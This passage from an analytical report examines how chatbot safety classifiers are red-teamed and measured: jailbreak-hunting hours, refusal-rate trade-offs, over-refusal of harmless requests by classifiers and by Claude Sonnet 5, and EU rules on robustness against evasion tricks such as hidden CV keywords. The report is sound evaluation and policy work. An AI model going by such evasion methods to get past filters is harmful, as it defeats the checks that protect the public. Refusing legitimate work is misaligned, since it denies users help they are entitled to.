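### Tester hours and attack success rates

Earlier sections mostly reported attack success rates. The tests of chatbot filters use several other measures.

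| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on prepared attacks | The share of a fixed set of attempts that succeed | Nobody adapts the attempts to the classifier |
| Tester hours | The human effort spent in total, or before a failure | An hour from an expert counts the same as one from a beginner |
| Failures per thousand queries | How often testers' queries lead to a serious failure | Careless extra queries make the system look safer |
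| Universal jailbreaks | Methods that work across all or nearly all test questions | A failure on a few dangerous questions doesn't count |

Tester hours measure the human effort that Apruzzese and colleagues found missing from research on attacks. They are also useful when there is no obvious set of starting texts, since a chatbot user can ask for the same information in endless ways. But the number of hours depends on who the testers are. Redwood's researchers could produce more blatant failures than their contractors could, because the two groups used different strategies.

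The time to the first failure also differs from the length of the whole test. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one serious failure in the final system took 30 hours to find, and that the one universal jailbreak of the single-exchange classifier took 100 hours. The total of 1,736 hours is the amount of testing the company paid for, not the time an attacker would need.

### One million harmless requests a day

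The table applies the published refusal rates from Anthropic's systems to a hypothetical chatbot that receives a million harmless requests a day. Anthropic measured these rates on ordinary traffic, which may have included a few harmful requests.

| System | Refusal rate (%) | Harmless requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | 44 | 440,000 |
| Improved classifiers with the prototype's rules | 1.74 | 17,400 |
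| 2025 chemical-weapons version | 0.38 | 3,800 |
| 2026 final system | 0.05 | 500 |

If users also sent 20 harmful requests a day and the 2026 system caught 19 of them, it would refuse 519 requests a day, of which fewer than 4% would be harmful. An operator who banned every user whose request triggered the classifier would ban mostly innocent people. The refusals would probably fall most heavily on students and scientists, whose questions resemble the prohibited ones. For example, the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

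The right threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong refusal. If $p$ is the probability that an exchange is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of missing it and $C_r$ the cost of refusing a harmless one, the operator should refuse when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_m + C_r}$$

Redwood's threshold of 0.18% would be correct if the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities and a miss were about 555 times as bad as a wrong rejection. An operator might choose an even higher ratio for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but the resulting threshold would lead the system to refuse a great many harmless requests unless the classifier separated them well from harmful ones.

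In the 2026 paper's own comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a drop of about 32%, and the two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but that calculation uses the 2025 figure of 0.38%, which came from a small sample and measured the increase over an unguarded model.

More false positives are acceptable when a classifier only alerts reviewers than when it blocks content. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying. The method does not block anything itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and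 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. At a million harmless conversations a day, that rate would produce 10,000 false alerts, which reviewers could sort by priority. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harm that both missed.

### What system cards disclose

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Because the model is better at cybersecurity tasks, Anthropic set a wider safety margin and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless uses. Anthropic reports that the classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but block more often than Claude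 Opus 5's do. Some professionals can avoid these blocks by using Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users.

In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the Opus 5 card, thezvi reports that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in the measures of robustness. He considers a small loss of protection acceptable in exchange for so many fewer interruptions. Whether he is right depends on what gets through, since the missing 1% could be trivial or include the most dangerous requests.

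System cards also report refusals by the model itself, which are easy to confuse with refusals by a classifier. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, in one set of cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. This result shows the same trade-off in the model, but it does not measure the classifiers around it.

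Outsiders can send prompts to a public chatbot, but they can't inspect its classifiers or repeat the company's measurements on private traffic. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security reasons. Cunningham and colleagues thank British and American government testers and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the system, but their comparison of the four systems counts only failures from Anthropic's own programme. Full disclosure could help attackers, so an independent tester would need private access to check the claims.

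An outsider also can't tell whether a classifier is switched on for all traffic. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biological classifiers did not cover those chats for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report, and red teaming a working classifier would not have revealed it. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei has called for mandatory independent testing and for outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Such evaluators could check where the classifiers run as well as how well they work.

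## What law and standards require of deployed classifiers

The companies in the previous section chose which tests to run on their classifiers and which results to publish. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will legally require protection against adversarial examples, but only for systems it counts as high-risk. That leaves out almost every classifier discussed so far, and the Act doesn't specify how robust high-risk systems have to be.

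### Which text classifiers are high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The table shows how that list applies to some text classifiers.

| What the classifier does | High-risk use? | Point in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Filters job applications | Yes | 4(a) |
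| Sorts emergency calls by urgency | Yes | 5(d) |
| Grades students' essays | Yes | 3(b) |
| Helps authorities assess evidence in asylum applications | Yes | 7(c) |
| Blocks spam and phishing | No | – |
| Scores public comments for toxicity | No | – |
| Flags misinformation on a social network | No | – |
| Checks a bank chatbot's replies for financial advice | No | – |

The list describes uses, so the same model can be high-risk in one product and not in another. A toxicity classifier for public comments is not on the list, but a version sold to employers to monitor how staff treat each other might be, since point 4(b) covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. Emotion recognition is also on the list, but the Act limits that term to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so a sentiment classifier for written reviews is not covered.

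A system can be on the list even if a person makes the final decision. For example, the European Commission considers software that ranks job candidates high-risk even when recruiters can override the rankings, because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. A provider (the company that develops a system or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) can claim an exemption if a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if the system profiles people, as many job-application filters do.

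Some of these classifiers give people an obvious reason to fool them. A job applicant can add keywords to a CV in white text, much as phishers hide a novel in an email. Few people would want to fool an emergency-call classifier, but a frightened person texting for help may misspell the most important word in the message.

### One misspelling, two legal standards

Article 15(4) of the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults. Article 15(5) requires measures, "where appropriate", against several kinds of deliberate attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion.

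Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the Act sets a stricter standard for accidents than for attacks. They suggest this is because a provider has more control over its own system's errors than over what attackers do. If they are right, a misspelling made by accident falls under a stricter rule than the same misspelling made on purpose. A tester can't tell the two apart from the text alone, so it would be simpler to test both together and report separately how often random and chosen misspellings cause an error.

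Paragraph 5 also refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties". A job applicant is authorised to submit a CV, so a provider might argue that hidden keywords fall outside the rule. That reading seems weak, because the Act explicitly mentions adversarial examples, and the people who submit them often have permission to use the system. No court has had to settle the question, since the duty does not yet apply.

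### What "appropriate" leaves open

Nolte and colleagues infer the meaning of "appropriate" from other parts of the Act. The provider has to consider the system's intended purpose, the state of the art, and the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It may leave acceptable risks in place, and it has to balance robustness against the other requirements, including accuracy. They accept that no provider can anticipate every attack, because attackers adapt to each defence.

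The Act contains no metrics or thresholds for robustness, as *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the provider has to decide which attacks to test, how many queries to allow and what failure rate is acceptable. The paper argues that a robustness claim means little until the provider states which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which changes to the input. For an emergency-call classifier, that might be the share of life-threatening calls ranked as urgent when callers make typing errors.

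The choice of measure can favour the provider. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness as the difference between accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs, so a smaller difference counts as better. By this measure, the worse of the two invented classifiers in the first section would look far more robust, because its accuracy fell by 35 points under the search while the other's fell by 60, although both ended at 35%.

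The duty also applies to the whole system, whereas most experiments in earlier sections tested only a model. A provider could partly meet the duty by stripping invisible characters from CVs or comparing the visible text with the hidden text. But Nolte's team read Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component separately before judging the whole system. On that reading, a provider could not rely on a combined result like Microsoft's 99% without checking how the text classifier performed on its own.

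### The draft standard on evasion

EU product laws often set general requirements and leave the details to technical standards. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, originally by April 2025. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each finished standard and, if the standard accurately reflects the law, list it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show that its own approach is good enough.

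CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first published standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, says it takes effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't specify how well a classifier should withstand hidden keywords.

The standard that matters most for evasion is prEN 18282, a draft on cybersecurity that Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists as under development. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* records that it went to enquiry, when national members and others comment, on 7 May 2026. DIN, Germany's standards institute, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a protective measure achieves its goal.

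The draft's table of contents, in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate headings for preventing, detecting and responding to evasion, for choosing relevant attacks, and for assumptions about what the attacker knows. A provider following the draft would therefore have to address at least part of a threat model. But the acceptance criteria share one page with five other headings, so there is little room for separate pass marks for a CV filter and an emergency-call classifier. The draft probably leaves the provider to set those.

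Tamponi and colleagues expected this problem. They want general standards for shared terms and principles and more specific ones for each field. They also want a public collection of tests that providers can update. For CV filters, the collection could include tests for white text, invisible characters and keyword lists, and providers could add new tricks as recruiters find them.

The first edition may also appear before its drafters have addressed all the criticism. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted temporary measures to speed up work on AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that if an enquiry ends positively and the bodies skip the formal vote, they will address the comments in the next version. If they do this with the cybersecurity draft, an expert who objects that its evasion tests are too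 weak may have to wait until the second edition for a response.

### The new dates and what they exempt

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 but don't yet apply, partly because of delays in writing the standards. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The earlier date applies to a filter for job applications, and the later one may apply to a classifier built into a medical device.

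Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly after them. A company could start selling a CV filter in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many emergency-call classifiers, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

This exemption could discourage repairs. If a provider retrains an exempt filter to resist hidden keywords, an authority might consider the retraining a significant change and require the provider to meet all the high-risk requirements. The Commission could remove this disincentive by making clear that routine retraining against known attacks does not count as a significant change.

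One new rule in the Omnibus will affect some text filters sooner. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can apply even to a provider that did not intend this use, if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The Omnibus recitals, which explain the law but are not strictly binding, list content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Under the recitals, providers should also plan for foreseeable ways around these safeguards and correct those that users report. An image service that checks prompts with a text classifier would therefore have to consider misspelled and reworded requests.

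### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Comment moderation is mostly outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, but Article 15 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year. Small companies are generally exempt. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year and break the indicators down by language, which could show that a classifier works well in English but badly in Maltese.

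These figures may be of little use for measuring evasion. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 comments, users appeal against 5,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 2,000. It could report an error rate of 2%. If abusive users then find a disguise that gets 50,000 comments past the classifier, the reported rate stays at 2%, because nobody appeals against a comment that remains online. The rate gives some information about false positives, but it misses wrongly removed comments whose authors never appealed.

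A platform could also have people check a random sample of all comments, including those the classifier allowed. This would measure average error but could easily miss a new disguise. If one comment in 10,000 used it, a sample of 5,000 would have about a 61% chance of containing none. To measure resistance to evasion, the platform would have to disguise comments it had already caught and submit them again.

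By law, very large platforms must assess serious risks from their services, including the effects of intentional manipulation, and pay for independent audits. An auditor could ask for evasion tests. The Omnibus recitals make these assessments and audits the starting point for checking AI systems built into these platforms.

### NIST's taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its 2025 report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by when they occur in the system's life. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model after deployment, while a poisoning attack tampers with the training data or the model itself. These terms closely match those in the AI Act, so a provider could use the report's categories to decide which attacks to consider.

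NIST presents no mitigation as a complete solution. It warns that adversarial training and randomized smoothing can lower accuracy, and that formal verification takes a great deal of computation. This helps a European provider establish what the state of the art can achieve. It would be hard to argue that "appropriate" means immune to evasion when a leading standards agency says that no known method provides this.

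### Should adversarial testing be mandatory?

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 15 requires measures against adversarial examples in high-risk systems, but does not explicitly require providers to search for them. The best argument for requiring this search is that ordinary tests can miss a classifier's vulnerability almost completely. When a classifier screens job applications, for example, a rejected applicant can't discover that other people got through with hidden keywords, and the employer may not notice either.

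A legal duty to reach a particular score would be easy to game. The dispute over TextFooler showed that a provider could get a much better score for the same classifier by choosing stricter filters for the search. A provider could also disrupt some searches by making the classifier overconfident. Providers would have plenty of opportunity to do this, because the Act requires an outside assessor for very few of the uses in Annex III. Most providers of CV filters, for example, will assess their own products.

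There is also no agreed threat model to write into the law. Synonym replacement is a poor test for a CV filter if applicants mostly add hidden keywords, and a test that allows thousands of queries makes little sense if each applicant can apply only once. But an applicant might practise on a copy of the same commercial filter, so the authority can't assume that each applicant is limited to one query.

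The amount of work for small providers depends on the test. At the speed TextFooler reached on long film reviews, a search on 1,000 CVs might run overnight. If it produced 200 successful versions, and three people each spent three minutes per version checking whether the correct label had changed, the checking would take 30 hours in total. A small company could probably manage that once. It may find it harder to hire someone who can adapt the search to its defences, and to repeat the test each time it retrains the classifier. The Omnibus extends a simplified form of quality management to all small and medium-sized providers, but they must still meet Article 15.

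A duty to test and disclose would avoid some of these problems. The provider would have to state who might want the classifier to fail, which changes and how many queries the test allowed, and how many of the altered texts kept their correct label. It would also give the authority the texts, so the authority could repeat the test or try a stronger search for changes that cause errors. Sector standards could add a short list of required attacks, such as white text for CV filters. For an emergency-call classifier with no likely attacker, the provider could put the same effort into testing misspellings and transcription errors from real calls.
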